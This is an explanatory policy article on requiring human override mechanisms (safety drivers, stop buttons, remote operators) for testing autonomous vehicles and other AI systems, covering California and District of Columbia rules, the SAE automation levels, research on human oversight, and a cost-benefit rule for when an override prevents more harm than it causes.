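# Requiring a Human Override as a Condition of Testing Autonomous AI

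## What an override requirement is and how it entered testing law

An override lets a person take control of an autonomous system or stop it, whatever the system is doing. Some regulators require an override before a company may test such a system in public. This override requirement is usually a condition of a testing permit, which allows a company to run a system in real-world conditions before general use. Most of the experience with these rules comes from self-driving vehicles. Nevada (2011) and California (2012) passed the first U.S. state laws on these vehicles, and in 2014 California had to apply its law to a car that nobody inside could drive.

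In May 2014, Google announced a two-seat prototype car with a top speed of 25 mph. Google's announcement, *Just press go*, described a vehicle with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, only "buttons to start and stop" and a screen showing the route. The company planned to build about a hundred. According to Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014), employees who used Google's earlier self-driving Lexus cars relaxed so much that they might not have been ready to take over in an emergency. This was partly why Google designed the prototype to drive without needing a person to take over.

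California's 2012 statute, which LegalFix's *Section 38750* reproduces, allows testing on public roads only with a person in the driver's seat who is monitoring the vehicle and can take "immediate manual control" if the technology fails or another emergency arises. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) turned this into detailed testing rules, which took effect in September 2014. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints them. They required the "test driver" to be either in "immediate physical control" of the vehicle or actively monitoring it and able to take over such control. This person is usually called a safety driver.

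Those driver requirements don't mention a steering wheel. Electronic Design's *California wants autonomous cars to have steering wheels* pointed this out and relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Bernard Soriano, the official in charge of the rules, interpreted "immediate physical control" as requiring a wheel, a brake pedal and an accelerator. That reading is fair, because the rules define "conventional mode" as a person in the driver's seat operating or driving the vehicle. "Control" therefore seems to mean driving, which a stop button does not allow. But a joystick would arguably satisfy the same words. The legislature could also have named the hardware, as it did in the statute's separate provisions on vehicles for public use, which list the brake, the accelerator pedal and the steering wheel as ways for an operator to take control.

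The rule may be written that way partly because of how power is divided between the state and federal governments. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017) explains that states license drivers and make traffic law, while the federal government sets standards for the design and construction of vehicles. A rule about what a driver must be able to do falls within state authority, but it also determines much of what the car must contain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, agreed in a letter to Google, *Interpretation ID* (2016), that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, though the brake standard does require a foot control.

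Google complied by fitting temporary controls. Engadget's *Google's fix to test self-driving cars* (2014) reported that staff could easily remove them after testing, and that the same prototypes needed no manual controls at Moffett Field, a federal property where Google was leasing space. The DMV issued its first permits on 16 September 2014, to three companies for 29 vehicles, according to Associated Press' *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014). In May 2015 the head of Google's project announced that a few of the new cars would drive on the streets of Mountain View that summer, with safety drivers aboard and a removable steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal (Urmson, *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, 2015).

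Google's original announcement already said that safety drivers would begin with early vehicles that had manual controls, so it doesn't quite fit some press accounts of a state forcing a steering wheel on an unwilling company. Google and the DMV disagreed more sharply over what should come after testing. In December 2015 the DMV published draft rules for public use that again ruled out cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Google said it was "gravely disappointed", according to *Google Is 'Disappointed' With California's New Self-Driving Cars Rules* (Korosec, 2015).

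### Taking control, stopping and vetoing

With its removable wheel fitted, Google's prototype had more than one kind of override. The wheel and pedals let a safety driver take control from the automation, which is called a takeover. Without the wheel, an occupant could still stop the car. In *Letting Go Of The Wheel*, NPR's Henn (2015) described one button that made the car pull over and a big red one, under a Plexiglas shield between the seats, that made it stop. Urmson compared the red button to the one in an elevator, which he had never pressed but found "kind of comforting". Henn called it "the classic illusion of control". Soriano read the rule as requiring more than a stop button.

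Taking control of a car demands more of a person than stopping it. The person has to know where the car is, what is around it and what to do next, perhaps within a second or two, whereas pressing stop only requires deciding that the car should not go on. The car then has to stop somewhere safe, because a dead halt in a fast lane can be more dangerous than whatever prompted it. The condition a system should reach after a stop, such as parked off the road, is called its safe state.

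A pull-over button is meant to bring the car to a safe state, but in a car without a steering wheel, only the car's own software can steer to the kerb. The person pressing the button has to rely on the system they have just stopped trusting. An override is independent if it works even when the AI fails or acts against it, and this kind of pull-over button has little independence.

An override can also let a person veto a single action while the system keeps running. For example, the federal lighting standard requires that a person be able to cancel a turn signal by hand. Google wanted its software alone to control the signals and argued that an occupant who cancelled one could make the car less safe. NHTSA understood the argument but replied that it could not set the requirement aside through interpretation alone. Vetoes work well for systems that propose an action and wait, such as a program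 that asks before it sends a payment. They are poorly suited to driving because a car makes many small corrections every second and nobody could approve each one.

Google's objection to the turn-signal control reflected a general worry that people would use controls at the wrong moment. Such a mistake is a harmful intervention if the takeover or stop causes harm that the system would have avoided if left alone. Henn's report describes the example Google's designers had in mind, in which a passenger wakes from a nap, gets spooked and grabs the wheel. This is a real problem for cars carrying the public, but less of one when a trained employee's whole job is to watch the road. The worry is therefore a stronger argument against keeping the wheel in finished cars than against requiring one in test cars.

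### Where the override sits

Wheels, pedals and red buttons are in the machine. They need a person within reach, but no communications link.

A person outside the vehicle can also provide the override. A remote driver can steer and brake the car, while a remote assistant only advises the system. This difference matters for an override requirement because an assistant whose advice the system can reject does not control the car. When California proposed permits for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, it wanted a remote operator to replace the safety driver. The Eno Center for Transportation gave the example of a trained person at a computer who watches one car and takes over if it meets a hazard it cannot handle. This kind of override requires a working connection. If the connection drops, the car's own computer keeps driving unless its designers have made it stop.

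The last place an override can act is the system's supply of power or network access. Someone cuts the electricity to a computer, or closes the connection through which a program acts on the outside world. This can be more independent of the system than a button that works through the system's own software, provided the system cannot control the switch. It suits software in a data centre much better than a car, because a car that loses power at 60 mph keeps moving and may have lost some of what it needs to slow down safely.

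### The levels of driving automation

How much an override requirement changes a vehicle depends on how much its designers already expect of the person inside. The standards body SAE International sets out the common six-level scale for this in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | The person's part while the feature is on |
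|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with continuous help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervises constantly while the system handles steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Need not watch the road, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | None, within the conditions the system was designed for |
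| 5 | Full driving automation | None, in any conditions a human driver could manage |

Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems: hardware and software that drive the vehicle without continuous human control. At Levels 1 and 2 an override requirement adds almost nothing, because the person is the driver anyway. At Level 3 the design itself depends on a takeover. At Levels 4 and 5 the designers have written the person out, and a requirement for a safety driver writes one back in, which is what happened to Google. (Documents of the period can mislead here. Google called its car "Level 4" on a separate NHTSA scale from 2013, where 4 was the top and meant full self-driving.)

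A level describes the role a person is supposed to have, and SAE International says explicitly that it does not measure performance. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. Similarly, putting a safety driver in a Level 4 prototype does not make it a Level 2 car. A company that calls its prototype Level 4 has told a regulator what the car is meant to do but has given no evidence of how often it fails. The 2021 edition also added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), which gives rule-writers a shared vocabulary for remote overrides.

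### Testing and deployment

California law separates testing from deployment largely by who operates the vehicle and why. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines testing as operation on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the technology. A draft by California DMV (2016) defined deployment as operation by members of the public. The car itself may not change between testing and deployment, but by the time it is deployed, more should be known about how it fails.

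Regulators know little during testing. In WGBH's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Drivers Ready To Take Over* (2016), Brian Soublet, the DMV's chief counsel, said the department still had to learn whether the cars could cope with all the usual weather, whether their sensors would detect changes in the road surface, and what would happen if the technology failed in an emergency. Google's Lexus fleet had already logged nearly a million autonomous miles when Urmson announced the Mountain View tests, which he equated to about 75 years of typical American driving. That is not much evidence about rare, serious failures. If a fleet drives a million miles without a serious crash, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of miles, at 95% confidence) still allows a true rate of about one such crash every 330,000 miles. Safety drivers were also supervising the Lexus cars, so the record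 measured the software and the person together, and the software alone might have done worse.

The 2014 rules also required manufacturers to test first under controlled conditions resembling the roads they planned to use, and to have "reasonably determined" that it was safe to test on those roads. Manufacturers made that judgment themselves. They also had to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, which would compensate people after a crash but not directly prevent one. The safety driver was there to handle failures the manufacturer had not foreseen.

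Consent is the other difference. A safety driver takes the job knowing what it involves, and the 2014 rules required the manufacturer to provide training in the system's limits. A cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to the risk and usually cannot tell what the software can do. The cyclist does not consent to deployment either, but by then a regulator can at least point to the system's record when it imposes the risk. In a test, it imposes a risk of unknown size so that somebody can find out how large it is. An override is one way to limit that risk during the test.

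An override requirement also limits what testers can learn. In December 2015, Korosec reported the DMV's position that manufacturers had to test driverless vehicles further on public roads before the public could have them. Yet the state's testing rules still required a driver in the seat. Google could collect evidence about how its car behaved with a person ready to step in, but would have to infer how it would behave with nobody there.

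### The device, the person and the authority

To work in practice, an override needs a device, a person who can use it, and authority for that person to do so. A rule can require only one of these.

California's 2014 rules were most detailed about the safety driver's qualifications. The driver needed three years with a licence, a nearly clean driving record, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years, and training that included practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The rules were less detailed about the driver's authority. The manufacturer had to certify the driver as competent and authorize him or her to operate the vehicle, but this did not settle whether the driver could end a test run when a supervisor wanted to see how the car would cope. As Soriano's reading showed, the requirement for an override device had to be inferred. A later California statute on a pilot project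 in Contra Costa County is more explicit about equipment. In the text given by FindLaw, it permits tests of vehicles "not equipped with a steering wheel, a brake pedal, or an accelerator".

Google planned nearly the opposite arrangement for Moffett Field. Its prototypes were designed with a stop button, and Engadget reported that after a month or two of testing there, they would not need trained backup drivers on board.

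Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, is a current example of a car tested with a person on board who has no driving controls. Its engineering prototypes ran on public roads with a steering wheel, which Electrek called normal at that stage. *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla was testing a version without one in Austin, Texas. *Le Cybercab de Tesla entre dans sa phase de test réel* (Begeek, 2026) adds that the car has no pedals either, and that a safety monitor rides in the passenger seat. The monitor can watch the road as closely as any safety driver, but can intervene only through whatever other means Tesla has provided. This car could be tested under a rule that required only a trained person on board, but not under California's 2014 wording, which specified a driver's seat and "immediate physical control".

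## Whether to require an override at all

Companies that test on public roads usually want someone ready to intervene, at least at first. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, begins road testing with a trained operator in the driver's seat, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. An override requirement therefore changes little for a cautious company, but it matters when a company would rather drop the operator early or would train one badly.

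### The case for a mandate

Before a test, nobody knows how often the system will fail. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about one every 57,000, according to Fortune (2026). By Tesla's own benchmark, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean about four over the same distance. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of collision, but no regulator could have known the Austin figure before the cars ran. Even a long record can be disputed. Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles, but David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in another Fortune article (2026), says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

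Testing puts many people outside the test at risk. An undated essay, *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, concedes this and compares test cars to teenage learners, who may also use public roads, at first with an adult supervising. The comparison supports requiring the supervisor as much as it supports allowing the test. It also understates the risk in one respect, because a learner's bad habit is limited to one driver, while a software fault is present in every car running the same version and can recur across the fleet until somebody notices.

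Developers gain from finishing first, while people outside the company bear much of the harm from a crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Congress that companies have "significant incentives" to cut corners on safety in ways that put other road users at risk (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Damages claims discourage this, but they come only after a crash has hurt somebody, and a start-up running out of money may not expect to be around to pay. A mandate also protects a careful company from rivals that would save money by testing without a driver.

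A safety driver adds a modest cost during testing. Suppose test cars average 20 mph and a safety driver costs $40 an hour. Supervising 100,000 miles then takes 5,000 hours and costs $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of developing the software. A taxi service with thousands of cars could not afford the same cost per mile, because saving the driver's wage is much of the reason to automate. Test drivers also help a company find faults without having the crashes. An article carried by Consumer Watchdog describes 13 occasions on which Google concluded from simulation that its car would have hit something if the driver had not taken over.

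### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument against relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they expect a kind of oversight that, according to the evidence, people cannot perform. The policies also lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Officials feel secure because a human is checking, and vendors and agencies escape responsibility when the check fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

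Later evidence supports his doubts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Trained people also don't always use an override they have. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines, Bar-Ilan University law professor Oren Perez (2026) reports that pilots abandon an unstable landing approach and go around in only about 3% of cases, although they are required to.

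Green's argument applies less directly to a safety driver than to an official reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. The driver can see the car drifting towards a cyclist, while the official may have no way to see that the recommendation is wrong, and may never find out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A safety driver can change the outcome with the wheel and brakes, and can see many of the relevant facts through the windscreen. Self-control is the weak point, because attention fades when a person watches a machine that rarely needs help, as experiments on takeovers also show. The driver's intentions can also be a problem if the employer rewards long runs without a takeover.

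This reply justifies requiring an override only if drivers actually catch failures, which a regulator can ask a company to show. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that a credible case for supervised testing must show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the system's pattern of failures is one a person can supervise. These requirements are close to Green's own demand for evidence, applied to a single job.

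People can also get better at using an override. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a Boston-area station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. Two incidents prove little, but the faster response did not require redesigning the button.

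### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest a complex automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core. Operators had to infer it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full throughout. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their decision separately from the design that left them misinformed.

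She applies the idea to the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

These concerns don't make a safety driver's ability to brake any less useful to pedestrians. A regulator can require a safety driver and still hold the permit holder responsible for foreseeable lapses of attention. How the regulator assigns responsibility affects how well the override works, because a company that expects its driver to take the blame has less reason to shorten shifts or improve warnings. Elish's evidence concerns how the public perceives blame, not how courts divide liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation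 machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. This is a reason for permits to require recorded data and a prompt investigation as well as an override.

The problem may be worse for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sending payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how agents ask their own users for approval, which makes the user the overseer. Unlike a safety driver, a user who clicks "approve" on a request they half understand may have no training and no employer who can share the blame.

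### Frozen designs and other safeguards

A rule that requires specific hardware can hold back better designs and stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. A regulator can avoid most of this by specifying what the person must be able to do, letting engineers decide how, and setting a date to review the rule. Such a rule would still exclude a car like the Cybercab if it required that someone be able to drive the car. Whether that exclusion is worthwhile depends on how well other safeguards would protect people.

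A speed limit is the simplest of these. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared), a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 59 metres from 45 mph. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so slower crashes also do less damage. But a speed limit makes an override more effective as well as less necessary. Perez uses trains to make the general point that no law can shorten the distance needed to brake from a given speed, but a law can limit the speed so that the train can stop soon enough.

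Restricted areas remove hazards that the designers know about. Waymo ran its driverless cars in part of metropolitan Phoenix only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and did not run them in heavy rain or dust storms. But a pedestrian who does something unexpected inside the area is still exposed to hazards the designers missed.

Performance standards let a company prove safety by any means it likes, so they don't lock in a particular design, but the proof is hard to get. A company would need about 600,000 miles without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than 0.5 such failures per 100,000 miles. It can collect some evidence in simulation or on a track, but it needs supervised road miles to learn how the car copes with real traffic. A performance standard therefore works better for deciding when the safety driver can leave than for deciding whether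 to have one at the start.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of protection among several, because oversight cannot address every risk. Limits on speed and weight may make a light delivery robot that moves at walking pace so safe that an override adds almost nothing, but that is much harder to argue for a two-tonne car at 45 mph.

### A decision rule

Overrides can also cause crashes. In October 2018 a Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in Mountain View when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took over and steered right, into the path of a motorcycle that was overtaking at about 28 mph, according to Waymo's accident report (2018). The rider was hurt. Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that, in simulation, the software would have avoided the collision by slowing and moving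 slightly within its lane. If the simulation is right, the driver's intervention was harmful.

A human takeover can end in a crash even when there is no emergency. Electrek (2026) reported that in July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so a remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes another crash, in January 2026, in which a remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

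A regulator should therefore require an override when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes plus its cost. Over a given number of miles, the condition is:

F × p × S > N × q × H + C

Here F is the number of dangerous failures, p is the share that the override prevents, and S is the average severity of the crashes that would have followed. N is the number of needless takeovers, q is the share of them that cause a crash, and H is the average severity of those crashes. C is the cost of providing the override, in the same units as severity.

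The figures below are illustrative. They assume that every dangerous failure leads to a crash unless the safety driver catches it.

| Per 100,000 miles | Early system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 20 | 0.5 |
| Share caught | 80% | 50% |
| Crashes prevented | 16 | 0.25 |
| Needless takeovers | 50 | 20 |
| Share that cause a crash | 2% | 2% |
| Crashes caused | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total crashes without the override | 20 | 0.5 |
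| Total crashes with the override | 5 | 0.65 |

If all the crashes are equally severe, the override prevents a net 15 crashes in the early system and adds 0.15 in the mature one. At the $200,000 estimated above for 100,000 miles of supervision, each crash avoided in the early system costs about $13,000. In the mature system, the company would pay the same wages and have slightly more crashes.

Differences in crash severity can reverse the second result. Leaving cost aside, the override still reduces total harm in the mature system if the crashes it prevents are more than 1.6 times as severe as those it causes. This is plausible if the software's remaining failures include hitting pedestrians at speed while most bad takeovers end in scraped bumpers, but the motorcyclist's injury shows that it can't be assumed.

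The regulator has to apply the rule before knowing F, since measuring F is one purpose of the test. But failing to require the override for the early system would lead to far more crashes than requiring it unnecessarily for the mature one. If the regulator cannot tell which of the two systems an application concerns, requiring the override prevents crashes on average as long as there is at least about a 1% chance that it is the early one, again leaving cost aside. This is a strong argument for requiring the override at first, but it weakens as evidence accumulates.

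A test can meet the override rule and still be too dangerous to allow. A regulator might well refuse a permit for the early system, which crashes once every 20,000 miles even with its safety driver, nearly three times as often as Tesla's robotaxis did in Austin. Better software can also make supervision worse for a while, which is why Koopman and Osyk want a safety case to consider the expected failures together with how well people supervise the system. Suppose drivers catch 16 of 20 dangerous failures and miss four. If better software cuts the failures to 10, but drivers catch only half because they now see fewer of them, they miss five.

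Waymo's record allows a partial check against real driving. In 2019 its cars covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators. When an operator switched off the automation, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and, where necessary, how other road users would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues found that the car would have made contact with something in 29 cases, or about 0.5 per 100,000 miles. That rate is much closer to the mature system's in the table than to the early one's.

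More than 99.9% of these disengagements averted no contact, so there were at least 29,000 in all, many of them routine. If 2% of them had caused a crash, as the table assumes, there would have been about 580 crashes, so that rate could be realistic only for abrupt takeovers in traffic. The published categories do not separate out contacts caused by takeovers, but operators would have had to cause about one per thousand disengagements to cancel the benefit. Operators also averted five of the eight most serious events in the data, all crashes in which an airbag deployed or, in simulation, would have deployed. The simulations rest on Waymo's own models of human behaviour, and Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive.

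### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Nearly all the numbers on this rule come from vehicles. Perez studied AI systems more widely. He surveyed AI laws and found few binding requirements to make systems stoppable. He also examined what had stopped systems that caused harm, using 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently coded the remaining 1,400. Perez resolved differences between their codes using a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

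In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical means built into the system. Companies withdrew products in 76 cases, agencies issued orders in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut off access in 34. Many of these stops are not the kind of override a testing rule would require. For example, Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe death counts as a stop, although the pedestrian had already been killed.

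Perez also judged whether a stop would have been feasible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, usually because nobody had the legal authority to compel it. Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, accounted for 35 of the 632, but in 30 of these the missing element was technical. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents.

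This suggests that an override requirement would add something new to autonomous systems but do little about deepfakes or biased risk scores. The evidence is thin. The two models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of cases, and Perez describes his classification of autonomy as one of the less reliable parts of the coding. He did not preregister the breakdown by autonomy. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty or importance, and changed the coding of five.

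His category of missing technical stops also covers more than missing overrides. It includes the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, although the driver had a brake pedal. The car lacked a way to detect the white trailer in front of it. Some of the 30 cases may therefore be better evidence for automatic braking than for a human override.

Although the database includes near-harms, it is also less likely to record a stop that prevents an accident, because such stops are less likely to make the news. If a safety driver brakes in time, for example, the database may have no entry. A regulator applying the decision rule therefore cannot use the low number of technical stops to estimate what share of dangerous failures an override prevents.

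## What American jurisdictions have required of test vehicles

A District of Columbia law that took effect in April 2013 allowed a self-driving vehicle on public roads only if it had a "manual override feature" that let a driver take control at any time. The law, as given in D.C. Code's *Autonomous Vehicles*, also required a licensed driver to sit in the control seat, prepared to take over "at any moment".

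The law set separate requirements for the car and the driver. A company broke it if the car had no override feature, even if the driver was alert, and also if the driver fell asleep in a car with a working override. The law did not define the feature, but a driver had to be able to "assume control" with it, so a stop button would not have been enough. The law did not treat testing separately, so it applied to all driving by autonomous vehicles.

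California's statute, passed the year before, required only the person when a company was testing. Later rules also differ on whether the vehicle needs a particular device, whether someone must be inside it, how quickly that person must be able to act, and whether a remote person can take their place.

### The District of Columbia's missing permit

The D.C. Code's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Program* later created permits for testing with an operator in the vehicle or a remote operator. If the automated driving system fails while an operator is aboard, the vehicle must alert the operator and then either reach a safe state or require the operator to take over. If nobody is aboard, it must reach the safe state on its own. The testing provisions don't specify what a remote operator must be able to do, so the vehicle's software does much of the job that the 2013 law gave to the driver.

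Before using the remote option, a company must test with an operator aboard in the same operating conditions and reasonably determine that the vehicle can operate safely without one. The District's Department of Transportation (DDOT) then has to approve the change within 10 business days. That is very little time to judge whether the vehicle is safe without an operator aboard, particularly if the main evidence is the company's own determination.

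DDOT hasn't had to make that judgment because it has not started accepting permit applications. Until it does, the law allows testing without a permit as long as an operator is aboard and prepared to take over, and the company gives 10 business days' notice. In practice, this stopgap has become the District's rule. DDOT's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in the District* lists five companies that have given notice, including Waymo and Zoox, and describes the other three companies' tests as short-term and currently inactive.

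DDOT describes the rule as requiring an operator "behind the wheel". At least as of late 2024, the clause it cites required only someone "physically present in the vehicle" who was driving or prepared to take over. An operator in the passenger seat with a joystick would arguably satisfy the clause but not DDOT's description. California's officials had also read their 2014 rules more strictly than the wording required.

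The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, a bill introduced on 1 May, would give the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) 60 days from the law's effective date to release a permit for driverless testing, and another 120 days to release one for commercial service. Councilmember Charles Allen, who introduced the bill with two colleagues, wrote that DDOT had been responsible for developing the testing permit for years but that "progress has stalled".

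The bill would also "revive" the section that once contained the override requirement, which implies that the Council had repealed it. The revived section would control who may switch on an automated driving system and would no longer mention a manual override. Another provision would exempt vehicles designed only for automated driving from local equipment rules meant to support a human driver. Some autonomous vehicles could therefore operate without the controls that the District once required in all of them.

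In exchange, an applicant for a commercial permit would have to document that its vehicles can reach a safe state after a failure, and submit plans for dealing with emergency crews and for power or network outages. DDOT could refuse a permit if the vehicles would pose a greater risk of injury or death than "a human driver of average competence". DDOT would apply this performance standard using the company's record in testing or in other places, so it would be hard to apply to a company that has driven few miles.

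### California moves the person out of the car

California's first rules focused on the driver. The original statute, the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), required test drivers to be ready for a technology failure or other emergency. The 2014 rules, as reproduced by Autoblog, define a test driver as someone capable of taking over "at any time". This wording is slightly stricter, because a company could not defend an unready driver by arguing that no emergency had occurred. The rules also required training that matched the driver's experience to the system's technical maturity, which should have kept novices out of the least mature prototypes.

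California's 2012 statute, codified in section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, required safety devices only in vehicles for public use. The manufacturer had to certify that such a vehicle had an easily accessible mechanism for switching the automation off, would alert the operator to a detected failure, and could come to a complete stop if the operator did not take over. The testing provisions included none of these requirements. That makes some sense, since a prototype that could reliably detect its own failures would already have solved part of the problem the tests were meant to investigate. But it left the trained driver as the only safeguard against failures the car did not detect.

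The Contra Costa pilot law made an exception for cars with neither a driver nor driving controls. It confined them to a business park and a former naval weapons station, at speeds below 35 mph. According to the text on FindLaw, the law required a communication link with a remote operator in place of the driver. The link had to show the vehicle's location and status, and let the operator and any passengers talk to each other during a dangerous failure. The law did not require the operator to be able to stop the car. The speed limit, the restricted area and prior testing under controlled conditions were the main protections for people outside the car.

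The pilot law applied "notwithstanding" the 2012 statute, which suggests that the statute would otherwise have barred the project. But the pilot law also stated that it did not limit the DMV's power to write rules for testing with no driver inside. The 2012 statute still contains the sentence requiring a test driver in the driver's seat. The DMV's authority to allow driverless tests seems to rest on a different subsection, which directs it to set standards for safe operation "with or without the presence of a driver". A legislature could avoid this ambiguity by stating whether the regulator may waive an override requirement.

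The DMV's driverless testing permit became available on 1 April 2018. In the California Code of Regulations, *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver* requires the manufacturer to certify that its system is Level 4 or 5 and that each remote operator has the right class of licence and enough training. For vehicles offered to the public without a driver, CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also lists a communication link with a remote operator as a requirement. The new permit triggered an expiry clause in the Contra Costa law, under which the law would lapse at the start of 2019 unless the legislature extended it.

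California's rules, as they stood in April 2022, did not require a remote operator to be able to take over a test vehicle. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defined a test vehicle as one that needs a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" it. The remote operator had to engage and monitor the vehicle and be able to communicate with anyone inside, but the definition said only that this person "may also have the ability" to drive the vehicle or bring it to a safe state. The Eno Center's 2017 example of a remote operator, by contrast, was a person who could take over the car.

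Under that definition, a remote operator could watch a car heading for a pedestrian and have no way to stop it. California still required a person to supervise driverless tests but had made the override optional.

### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. The rules keep separate permits for testing with and without a safety driver, and a company must start with the permit that requires a driver.

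California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires the test driver to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and to be able to take "active physical control" at any time and respond "immediately" if the system fails. A separate list of duties is worded less carefully. Read literally, it requires the driver either to have "situational awareness" or to monitor actively and be able to take over, so a driver with only situational awareness would comply. The definition of a test driver requires the ability to take over in either case, so anyone copying the rules should copy both provisions.

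The rules also define the driver's seat, which the 2014 rules did not. It is a "sitting or standing position" inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the driving task, including steering, accelerating and braking. The definition doesn't specify a wheel and pedals, so a shuttle whose attendant stands at a joystick could have a driver's seat. A car with no driving controls, like Tesla's Cybercab, has no driver's seat under this definition and therefore doesn't fit the permit for testing with a driver. Its manufacturer would need a driverless permit, for which California first requires a minimum number of miles with a driver.

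#### Remote staff

The rules replace the role of remote operator with two roles, remote driver and remote assistant. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned both definitions with SAE International's after industry comments.

Remote drivers and assistants must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it stopped, with its automated functions off. This is an override requirement for driverless tests, and it is stronger than the 2022 definition. A remote assistant cannot steer the car but can stop it. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the same duties to vehicles in public use.

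The required stop is in the vehicle's "current travel path", which may be a live traffic lane. Under the same rules, companies must report any "vehicle immobilization", defined as a stop in an active lane from which the vehicle cannot continue by itself. Using the required override could therefore cause a reportable event. A remote assistant can also tell the system to go to a safe state, but that command, like the pull-over button in Google's prototype, relies on the software that may be failing. Requiring a plain stop as well is sensible, as long as staff know when to use each.

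The rules set no time limit for making the stop. A company must disclose the average and maximum delays in its connection with remote assistants and explain how it decides the number of assistants on duty. It must use a redundant network to monitor the vehicle's status and describe what the vehicle will do if the link fails. But the rules on remote assistants set no minimum number per vehicle, and the new definition of a test vehicle omits the phrase about continuous supervision.

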